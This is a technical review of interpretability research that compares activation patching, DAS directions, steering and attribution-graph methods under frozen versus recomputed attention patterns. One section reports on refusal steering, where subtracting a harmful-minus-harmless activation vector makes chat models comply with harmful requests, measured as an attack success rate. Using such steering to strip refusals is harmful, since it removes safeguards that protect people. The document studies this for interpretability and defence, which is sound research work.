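In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare two ways of copying information from a source run into a base run. Whole-state patching replaces the entire residual-stream vector at one token and layer. The other method replaces only the vector's component along a single direction learned through distributed alignment search (DAS).

DAS starts from a guess about what a state encodes, for example whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and looks for a direction that carries this variable. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the states in the base and source runs, and let $d$ be a vector of length one. The patched state is

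$$h_b + d\,d^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The product $d^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$ is the distance between the two states along $d$. The patch moves the base state by that distance along $d$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. Training starts from a random $d$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to maximize the patched model's confidence in the source prompt's answer, while the model's weights stay fixed.

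Learned directions often move the output further than the whole state does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. This matters because researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that a direction carries the variable. Since the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up approximately to the effect of the whole, a direction can exceed the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output the opposite way. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether this excess comes from the network or from the training objective, and froze attention to find out how it reaches the output.

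### Results over 18,221 sites

They used six models with 124 million to about 1 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, three Pythia models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 78 tasks cover grammar, the sentiment of reviews, facts about cities and other entities, and indirect object identification. In each task they patched one region of the sentence at a time, such as the subject or the verb, at every second layer. This gave 18,221 sites that the difference between the two prompts could reach.

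They measured the change in the logit difference between the source prompt's answer and the base prompt's answer, in units of $T$, the change from replacing the whole prompt. An effect of 1 means that a patch changed the logit difference as much as replacing the whole prompt. In the frozen runs, every head from the patched site onwards kept its attention weights from the base run.

| Effect, summed over sites | Share that freezing removes |
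|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 0.10 |
| DAS directions | 0.39 |
| Excess of DAS over whole-state patching | 0.58 |
| Same excess, with only the last position's attention frozen | 0.43 |
| DAS at the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect | 0.75 |

Based on the first three shares, the learned directions had about 2.5 times the summed effect of whole-state patching when attention was recomputed, and about 1.7 times when attention patterns were frozen. So even with frozen patterns, a learned effect doesn't estimate what the network does by itself. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites, and much of that excess passes through values, MLPs and the direct path to the logits.

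For the 4,300 sites in the last row, Tanyel and Ayvaz also tried whole-state patching of each site together with one other region of the same layer, in case the network used the two jointly, and still found no significant positive effect. The learned directions did move the output, but usually not by much. The median effect was 0.04 $T$, and nine in ten were below 0.43 $T$.

The training objective also matters. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, instead of making the source answer as likely as possible, its effect ended up close to that target. When they trained it to reach the full effect $T$ at every site, its effect again exceeded that of whole-state patching, and 0.55 of the excess came through attention.

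### The same patch at different sites

Tests on a film review prompt in Qwen2.5-0.5B show how much the result depends on the site. The base prompt is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should complete with "great" and not "terrible". The source prompt replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words. The last row of the table uses a different prompt, which ends in "I felt very".

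| Patched state | Whole state | DAS, patterns recomputed | DAS, patterns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Last position, after the last layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 (other prompt) | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, freezing attention removes 89% of the learned direction's effect, leaving about as much as patching the whole state produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced part of the difference to a head in layer 12. When they patched the learned direction on pairs with a negative source, that head attended much more from the last word to the verb, carrying the altered content to where the model forms its answer. Patching the whole state left this attention as it was in the base run. On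 pairs with a positive source, the learned direction lowered the head's attention to the verb and barely moved the answer (0.03 $T$), so the mean effect of 0.86 comes almost entirely from the negative-source half of the pairs.

Freezing attention cannot change the effect of a patch at the last position after the last layer, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow, and neither contains an attention pattern. Patching the learned direction there still has three times the effect of patching the whole state, and this excess comes entirely from the choice of direction. The "very" row is similar. By layer 12 the sentiment has not yet reached the last word, so patching the whole state has no effect, but a patch at that position can reach the logits without any attention head moving it there.

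### How a direction can raise an attention weight

A softmax responds very little to a score change when the weight is small. Suppose a head gives a token the weight $a$, and an edit raises that token's score by $s$ while the other scores stay the same. The new weight is

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{s}}{1 - a + a\,e^{s}}$$

The attention weight reaches one half when the score rises by $s = \log\frac{1-a}{a}$, which is close to $\log(1/a)$ for small $a$. For $a = 0.01$, this is a rise of 4.6. A rise of 1 increases the weight only to 0.03 and a rise of 2 to 0.07, but a rise of 6 increases it to 0.80. So when a natural change of state raises the score by 1 or 2, the token still gets little attention, and freezing the pattern removes almost none of the effect.

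Patching along a learned direction can produce a larger rise than patching the whole state because it can move the state in ways that the change of prompt does not. Suppose the source state differs from the base state by $(5, 0)$, and the head's score for this token increases by 2 for each unit of the second coordinate. Copying the whole state leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so the score stays the same. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two axes adds $(2.5, 2.5)$, which raises the score by 5 and an attention weight of 0.01 to 0.60. Copying the rest of the state change, $(2.5, -2.5)$, would cancel this rise.

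This is the best that any single direction can do. If $g$ is the gradient of the score and $\Delta$ the full change of state, the whole state changes the score by $g^{\top}\Delta$, while the largest rise along one direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^{\top}\Delta + \|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\right)$$

In the example this is (0 + 2 × 5)/2 = 5. The edit is no larger than the natural change (3.5 against 5 here), so a check on its size would not flag it. Testing on new prompts doesn't help either, because a direction that raises attention to a site on every prompt will also raise it on new ones.

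This account explains how such an effect is possible, but not where it happens. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved the result for the first layer that reads the patched state. In the film review, no head in that layer raised its attention to the verb by more than 0.02, and the rise they traced came one layer later, after other components had responded. Across sites, their formula predicted where learned effects run through attention no better than simple predictors did.

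Researchers also disagree about what such an effect means. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a learned direction can activate a pathway that the network leaves dormant, and called the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that the effect could be evidence of latent causal structure. The comparison with whole-state patching shows that the network made little use of the verb at layer 10 on these prompts, whatever an intervention there could make it do. It doesn't settle the disagreement, and Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim that it does.

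### Refusal steering with frozen patterns

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze attention during steering in *What Drives Representation Steering?* Their steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the residual stream at every token makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

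Their metric is the attack success rate, the share of responses that get past refusal. Steering should raise it on harmful prompts and lower it on harmless ones. To freeze the patterns, they ran the model without steering before each new token, saved all the attention weights, and then ran it with steering while forcing the saved weights. They also tried three other ablations:

| What Cheng and colleagues removed | Average loss, percentage points | Range over models and prompt sets |
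|---|---|---|
| All changes in attention patterns | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes in attention values | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

Cheng and colleagues give the losses as percentages, but they are differences between success rates and should be in percentage points. For example, Llama's success rate on harmful prompts was 2% without steering, 85% with steering, and 70% with steering and frozen attention patterns. Freezing therefore removed 15 of the 83 points that steering had added, or 18%. Calculated this way, the average loss over the six cases is about 10%.

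The success rate counts only responses that flip between refusal and compliance. If steering pushes a model well past the point where its answer flips, freezing attention can weaken the push considerably without changing the success rate. More than 10% of steering's effect on the logits could therefore run through attention.

There is a simple reason why this kind of steering depends so little on attention patterns. The experimenter adds the same vector $v$ at every token, and a head's attention weights sum to one. Leaving aside normalisation, the head's output with any pattern $A'$ is

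$$\sum_j A'_{ij}\,W_{OV}(x_j + v) \;=\; \sum_j A'_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j \;+\; W_{OV}\,v$$

The last term does not depend on the attention pattern. The head reads the steering vector in full however it redistributes its attention, so a changed pattern can alter only the mix of original content. Cheng and colleagues call $W_{OV}v$ the steering value vector. When they converted these vectors into logits, many heads favoured words connected with refusal or harm. One head in Gemma 2 2B favoured synonyms of "forbidden" under each of three methods for finding the steering vector.

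The attention pattern also changes less than one might expect when steering adds the same vector to every token. This shifts all the keys equally, and a shift that all scores share does not affect the softmax. Only the altered queries can then move attention between tokens. The key shift cancels exactly only without normalisation and position encodings, and only in the first layer after the steering vector is added, since later layers receive changes that differ from token to token.

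Cheng and colleagues also found weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They scored the connections between components with a gradient method, and almost none of the strongest ones lead into queries or keys. A single gradient can miss shifts in saturated attention. Their method reduces this risk by averaging over ten steering strengths, but the frozen runs are a better test because they don't use gradients.

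In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report when someone had added a steering vector to their activations and to name the concept it encoded. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it had not seen in training. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating attention heads hardly changed the detection rate. Ablating a head removes both its attention pattern and its values, and other heads may compensate, so this result doesn't show whether detection depends on changes in attention patterns.

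Fonseca Rivera and Africa also fitted a single matrix and constant vector to predict the change in the last layer's state from the added vector. On new concepts, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual changes. Attention shifts that differed strongly between concepts would be hard to fit this way, but the constant could absorb a shift common to all of them.

### Steering that works by changing attention

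Some steering methods act on attention patterns directly. In query-space steering, an experimenter adds a vector to the queries of the attention heads and leaves the residual stream, keys and values alone. Freezing the patterns would therefore remove the method's entire effect.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) examines other effects of this rerouting. In prompts of about 250 tokens, heads typically gave 80% of their attention to fewer than 30 tokens. Query-space steering often moved attention from these tokens to less important ones, and more so at higher steering strengths. The model then made mistakes on unrelated tasks. In one maths problem, its output said that the price of a pizza was missing, although the price was in the prompt.

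They first tried to keep attention unchanged by removing the parts of the steering vector that separate one key from another. This restored performance on the other tasks but largely eliminated the steering, even when they removed only the directions that account for 20% of the variation in the keys. For each head, their final method, SKOP, compares the keys of tokens that receive much attention with the keys of tokens that receive little, and removes only the parts of the steering vector that would move attention from the first group to the second. They applied it only to the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. Attention can still move among the tokens that receive much of it.

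| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | Query-space steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (target of steering) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K), accuracy in % | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions (ARC), accuracy in % | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Retrieval from 16,000 tokens, accuracy in % | 97.8 | 72.6 | 88.2 |

The retrieval figures come from a separate test that used a steering vector to make the model put its answers in quotation marks. At 1,000 tokens, steering without SKOP lowered retrieval accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%, so the loss grew with text length.

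Refusal steering kept most of its effect with patterns frozen, while query-space steering needs changed patterns. These findings don't conflict, because the two methods intervene in different places. Luo and colleagues also tested a method that, like Cheng and colleagues' method, adds a vector to the residual stream, and it lowered accuracy on the maths problems to 14.0%. They didn't measure how much of that loss came from changed attention, leaving that to future work. Cheng and colleagues measured only refusal and compliance in their frozen runs, not maths or retrieval. Residual-stream steering could therefore disturb attention enough to damage other abilities, even though its effect on refusal mostly doesn't depend on changed attention patterns. Testing a steered model on maths with its patterns frozen would show whether it does.

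### Averages and tasks that depend on routing

Whole-state patching kept 0.90 of its effect with frozen patterns, summed over thousands of sites, but this total can hide large losses at single sites. The figure would be the same if nine of ten equally important sites lost nothing and the tenth site lost everything. Sites with large effects dominate the sum, including the final state before the output, where freezing changes nothing by construction. Losses and gains can also cancel, because freezing enlarges the measured effect wherever it switches off self-repair.

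How much freezing shrinks an effect depends on whether the model has to read from a different token after the edit. In the film reviews, the sentiment words are in the same positions in both prompts, so a head can keep its attention weights and still pick up the new sentiment. Refusal steering is similar because the prompt contains the same request whether the model refuses or complies. But in indirect object identification and lookup tasks, an edit can change which token holds the answer, and freezing then hides much of the effect of components such as the S-Inhibition Heads, which act on queries.

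Indirect object identification accounts for only four of the 90 tasks in the study by Tanyel and Ayvaz, so it has little influence on their averages. The share of the learned effect that ran through attention varied even among the grammatical tasks. Freezing attention removed more of the effect on negative polarity, where a word such as "ever" needs an earlier word such as "no", than on subject–verb agreement. It also removed more on filler–gap sentences, where a question word such as "who" belongs to an empty position later in the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not establish which property of a task causes the difference.

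The averages also come from a narrow set of models and interventions, which limits how far they generalize. The 0.90 comes from base models with at most about a billion parameters, patched at the last token of one region at a time. The 8.83 points come from three chat models and a single behaviour, refusal, and Cheng and colleagues warn that some of their findings may be specific to it.

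## What do attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out?

An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, how features inside a model influence one another and the next word. A feature is a learned unit that becomes active for something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the topic of sport. Building the graph requires freezing every attention pattern, whereas a researcher who patches or steers a model can run the experiment both with patterns frozen and with them recomputed.

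### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They build a graph in five steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs using features of which only a few are active at a time. In their version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
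2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. With 10 million features, the altered 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.
3. For the prompt under study, add a constant error term to each MLP output to make up for what the transcoder got wrong. Freeze all attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run.
4. Compute the edges between features.
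5. Prune the weakest nodes and edges. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

After the third step, the altered model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past them.

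With the patterns and divisors frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The influence of one feature on another's input is then exactly linear. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$, leaving out the constant normalisation factors, the edge is

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s \sum_{\text{routes}} e_t^{\top}\,\pi_n \cdots \pi_2\,\pi_1\, d_s$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ is the vector it writes and $e_t$ is the vector with which the target reads. Each $\pi$ is one layer's step along a route. A step can leave the content where it is in the residual stream, in which case $\pi$ is the identity. Or a head $h$ can move it from position $j$ to position $i$, in which case $\pi$ is $A^h_{ij}W^h_{OV}$. If a feature writes to several layers, its edge sums the routes that start from each of them.

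### What a direct edge contains

An edge can include routes through several attention heads in a row. In the small network where ablating head $h$ lowers the logit by 5.6, a graph that treated $h$ as a feature would give it an edge of 3 to the logit, with 2 from the direct route and 1 from the route through the values of $g$. Another 1 would appear as a two-step path through an MLP feature. The graph would omit the remaining 1.6, which comes from the change in $g$'s attention.

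A direct edge in an attribution graph can run through attention heads but not through MLPs. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the Michael Jordan features have a direct edge to "basketball" even though attention heads must carry the information from the name to the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues' path patching uses nearly the reverse convention, in which a direct path can run through MLPs but not through other heads.

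Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda combined transcoders with frozen attention in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues follow their procedure closely. Other earlier work trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers to split each activation into a few active features.

### The same convention in gradient form

Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges with a backward pass through the original model. They block the gradient at every attention pattern, normalisation divisor and MLP output, which treats these quantities as constants. For a single head with weights $A$ and values $V$, this gives the frozen-pattern effect $A(\Delta V)$, which is exact for an edit of any size if the values depend linearly on the edit. A researcher who detaches attention patterns in code is therefore using the frozen convention, even without running an intervention.

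Relevance methods, which pass an output score backwards through a network and divide it among the components, also treat attention patterns as fixed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, RelP, to build attribution graphs whose nodes are the model's own MLP neurons, so the graphs need neither a transcoder nor error terms. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats the softmax and the activation functions as constant multipliers and blocks gradients through queries and keys. A neuron's score is its activation times the resulting gradient, so a neuron that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends scores zero.

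Where the network multiplies two signals element by element, as in gated MLPs, RelP halves the gradient, which splits the credit between the two factors. A head's output is also a product, of attention weights and values, but RelP assigns all of the credit to the values. Neither rule follows from the mathematics alone, and splitting the credit in attention too would produce different graphs.

A graph with frozen attention can still trace many effects through the values. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and attributed their activity to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of it only in the first three layers. They also recovered a known circuit for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", in which the model first retrieves Texas and then Austin. Frozen attention is enough to find these steps, but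 not to explain how the heads come to attend to "Dallas".

### Where the explanation stops

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally": "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph has strong edges from features at the first "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show why the heads read from that token. In small models, the reason is an induction mechanism, in which the heads attend to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt" and the current token is also "Aunt". The queries and keys carry this match, so the graph loses it when the attention patterns are treated as constants. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a step backwards here, since earlier methods could explain why the heads attend to "Sally".

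The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B and to features active on the text after it. But the model would copy the letter in the same way whichever option it chose, so the graph doesn't explain why it chose B. Further investigation found three "correct answer" features at the right option, and interventions showed that they were crucial.

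Because attribution graphs don't explain how attention patterns form, they can also make an input look unimportant. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting attention patterns. They chose most of their case studies so that attention was not the interesting part, and they call the graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

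Attribution graphs also have gaps that recomputing attention patterns alone would not fix. The graphs contain only active features, so they miss cases where the model's answer depends on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress other features that would lead the model to decline to answer. Error nodes can also hide most of a computation, as they did for a scrambled request to write malware.

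### Tests in the original model

A graph describes the altered model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked its predictions by changing features in the original model. They computed how changing a feature would alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers, set the outputs to those values, and let the later MLPs respond. They kept all attention patterns at their values from the unmodified run. The tests therefore show how well the transcoder imitates the MLPs with attention patterns fixed, but do not measure the influences that freezing removes.

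In one test they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed. The ranking of these changes agreed fairly well with the ranking of the influences in the graphs (the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Another test compared the two models' responses to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in their internal states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew quickly over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the frozen normalisation divisor cannot adjust as the state changes.

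They also point out that these experiments are almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because with frozen attention the edge and the experiment measure the same linear effect. The more informative test is whether a change spreads correctly through several features in a row. Even then, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation to change the model's answer.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) separate direct from multi-step effects with a different kind of freezing. They used circuit-tracer, an open-source library for building attribution graphs and intervening on features, with transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Ablating the features for the planned word made "an"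 less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts the model got wrong made "an" more likely.

They then repeated the interventions while freezing the model's other features, which blocked influence through intermediate steps. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. The plan therefore works largely through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". This experiment compared routes through MLP features, not through attention. Hanna and Ameisen describe the edges of their graphs as exact only for the attention patterns and normalisation divisors of the original run.

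### Splitting the attention score into feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, put the missing part back by explaining the attention scores themselves. If one writes the residual streams at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ as sums of active features, the score before the softmax becomes a sum over pairs:

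$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_m \sum_n a_m a_n\; v_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_n \;+\; \text{terms with the bias and the error}$$

Here $a_m$ and $v_m$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, and $a_n$ and $v_n$ are those of a feature at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. They add up exactly to the score, but with 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 of them for a single pair of tokens, and a researcher reads only the largest.

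It is also necessary to find out which heads carry an edge. Earlier graphs merged all heads and all routes, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the distance between layers. In GPT-2 small, every layer offers 13 possible steps (12 heads and the residual stream), so two features ten layers apart have about 138 billion routes between them, even before one counts the token positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and the share of head $h$ in it is

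$$a_s\,a_t\;\big(v_t^{\top}\,W^h_{OV}\,v_s\big)\,A^h_{ij}$$

for a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$. This step still uses the recorded attention weight, and the QK attributions then explain where that weight came from.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to prompts that the earlier graphs had left half explained, and tested each account by changing features in the heads' queries or keys:

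| Prompt and answer | What drives the attention | Effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of "Aunt", answer "Sally" | Features for names, and in particular for names of aunts and uncles | With the aunt-and-uncle features reduced in the keys, the model stops repeating "Sally" and suggests common aunt names |
| Opposite of "petit" (French for "small"), answer "grand" | "Opposite" features in the queries and adjective features in the keys | With the "opposite" features reduced, the model suggests synonyms of "petit" |
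| Year the war ended, answer "B" | "Correct answer" features in the keys | Moving these features to another option changes the answer |
| "The color of a banana is yellow?", answer "Yes" | Whether the colour in the queries fits the banana features in the keys | Replacing yellow with red in the queries flips the answer to "No" |

The banana question shows how much the choice of head can matter. In the earlier kind of graph, features on "banana" contributed to the judgement both when the prompt said yellow and when it said red, with no clear difference between the two. But different heads carried them. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and wrote a signal that the statement was plausible. Another group attended to it when the colour didn't fit and wrote a signal that something was wrong. The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. A graph that sums over heads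 doesn't show which heads carried the features, even though every number in it is correct.

Kamath and colleagues had to edit between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to change its answer on the "Sally" prompt. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many for the same effect. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when the edited heads no longer do. This is evidence of self-repair through changed attention in a commercial model, which the studies of GPT-2 and Pythia could not provide. But it comes from one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues leave closer study to later work.

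The method has several gaps:

- The pairs explain a score, but the softmax turns scores into weights by comparing tokens. If a token's score rises from 3 to 4 while its only competitor's rises from 0 to 5, its weight falls from 0.95 to 0.27. The attributions for the competing tokens are available, but a researcher has to look through them by hand.
- Error nodes can still hide a cause. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not work out in any detail how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes covered the inputs from other tokens.
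- Their account of induction leaves out position. If a text mentions two aunts, the model should probably read from the more recent one, and the feature pairs they report don't explain how it would.
- Edges through MLPs are no longer exactly linear, because the residual-stream autoencoders don't replace the MLPs as transcoders do. The new graphs gain an account of attention and lose some of the exactness of the old ones.

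### Replacing the attention layers too

Transcoders give MLPs more readable units, and several groups have tried to do the same for attention layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report informal, preliminary results from adding autoencoders trained on attention outputs to attribution graphs. The new features showed at which layer and token attention had acted, but they helped less than the researchers had expected because they were often easy to guess from the original graph.

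They preferred multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves from one token to another using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They take this as evidence that models spread some attention behaviour over several heads, which would make explanations that treat each head separately incomplete.

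Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, compare these methods with a third, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with many small units. The three methods treat attention patterns differently:

| Method | Where its attention patterns come from | Account of why attention goes there |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders on attention outputs | The original model | None |
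| Multi-token transcoders | Mixtures of the original model's patterns | None |
| Lorsa | New QK circuits that it learns, shared by groups of features | The learned circuits, which are hard to read |

In principle, Lorsa could complete the replacement, using transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa units for the heads. Researchers would still need to freeze the new attention patterns to make edges between features linear, because these patterns also depend on products of queries and keys. The benefit would be simpler attention units. However, Luger and colleagues point out that each unit in all three methods writes in a single direction, so a behaviour such as copying any word splits into many separate features.

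Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn features that predict the attention patterns directly. Each feature pairs one property of the query with one property of the key, and the sum of all pairs should reproduce the head's attention scores. They could not match the real patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features. In nearly every version they tried, about a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the predictive accuracy, and adding more features didn't help.

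### Tracing attention without replacement units

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that explains attention weights using one ordinary run of the model, without training any additional network. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ looks for a small set of signals whose removal would push the attention weight below a chosen threshold.

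The method first uses singular value decomposition to split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. A candidate signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. ACC++ then scores each candidate with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the actual value, reducing the problem of saturated attention weights. The calculation includes all the tokens that compete for the head's attention, so it also credits a signal that lowers a competing token's attention score. Finally, the method removes the highest-scoring signals one after another until the weight falls below the threshold.

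Repeating this for upstream heads gives a circuit whose edges run into queries and keys, whereas an attribution graph's edges carry content through values. Because the removal is calculated at a single head, it does not include compensation by other heads.

Franco and colleagues traced the indirect object task with 3,000 prompts in three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the repeated one. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling system describes as marking the second item of a parallel pair. Head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head, writes a matching signal at the final token, and Name Mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure.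 Averaging over both kinds of prompt would mix two different reasons for the same attention weight.

The labels are less reliable in larger models. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A signal counted as interpretable if a statistical test showed that its label distinguished its strongest examples from random text. Franco and colleagues warn that their labelling favours signals that directly attract attention to a token. It may miss signals that suppress competing tokens, although ACC++ counts them.

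### One head across many texts

QK attributions and ACC++ explain attention on particular prompts, but a head may behave differently on other text. To check this, researchers can use the interactive tool HeadVis, which shows a head's attention across a large dataset and computes QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps with rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because a query feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line matches a key feature for a line break after that sound. The head writes the same thing as in ordinary induction. Copying a repeated word and finding a rhyme differ only in the attention pattern, so they would look alike if the pattern were frozen.

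In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The QK attributions showed a feature for Zambia at the "a", where an earlier head had moved it from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seems to attend between places that don't belong together, and the weight fell to 0.08 when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". This is K-composition, and an attribution graph would contain the step that moved the Zambia feature but not the feature's effect on the later head's attention.

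Explanations of single examples don't always generalize. Based on its attributions, one head appeared to link the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999, such as 1 and 776 in 1776. When Luger and colleagues tested every year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They also examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not tell whether a head prefers one token only when another is absent.

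### Retraining a model to attend to fewer tokens

The methods so far explain the attention a model already has. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) instead changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. It adds a gate to every attention weight that either lets the weight through or sets it to zero, then fine-tunes the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original level. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections with a loss target of 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44% with a target of 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25.

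They then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution behind an edge. Pairs with a closed gate contribute exactly nothing, so the calculation can skip them, which cut the time for one graph from several hours to several minutes.

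For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", while in the original model it took more than forty heads to carry that share. Draye and colleagues could then trace what determined the queries and keys of those five heads. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, which broadly agrees with Kamath and colleagues' findings on antonyms in a much larger model.

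The graphs of the sparse model still treat its attention patterns as constants, and tracing the queries and keys remains a separate step. The graphs also describe the retrained model, and a similar loss or similar benchmark scores do not establish that the original GPT-2 relies on the same five heads. A researcher who wants to explain the original would have to test those heads in it. Draye and colleagues measured the factor of 16.1 only on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on sequences of only 64 tokens. They did not measure it on OLMo because training transcoders for that model required too much compute.

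## When does each choice mislead, and how should an experiment be run?

Both frozen and recomputed attention patterns can give misleading results in patching and ablation experiments. Freezing can combine attention weights and values that never occur together in the model, while recomputing lets one unnatural edit disturb every later head.

### Objections to freezing

Suppose the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the source prompt swaps the first two names. The answer to both is "Mary", which is the second word in the base prompt and the fourth in the source prompt. Suppose also that a Name Mover Head puts all its attention weight on the correct name, and that reading "Mary" adds 3 to the logit difference while reading "John" subtracts 3.

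If we copy only the head's values from the source run and freeze its pattern, the head still reads the second word, which now holds the value for "John", so the logit difference falls by 6. Copying only the pattern also lowers it by 6, because the head then reads the fourth word, which is "John" in the base prompt. If we copy both, the head reads "Mary" again and the logit difference doesn't change. The interaction between attention weights and values is therefore +12, and each partial patch produces an error that the model doesn't make on either prompt.

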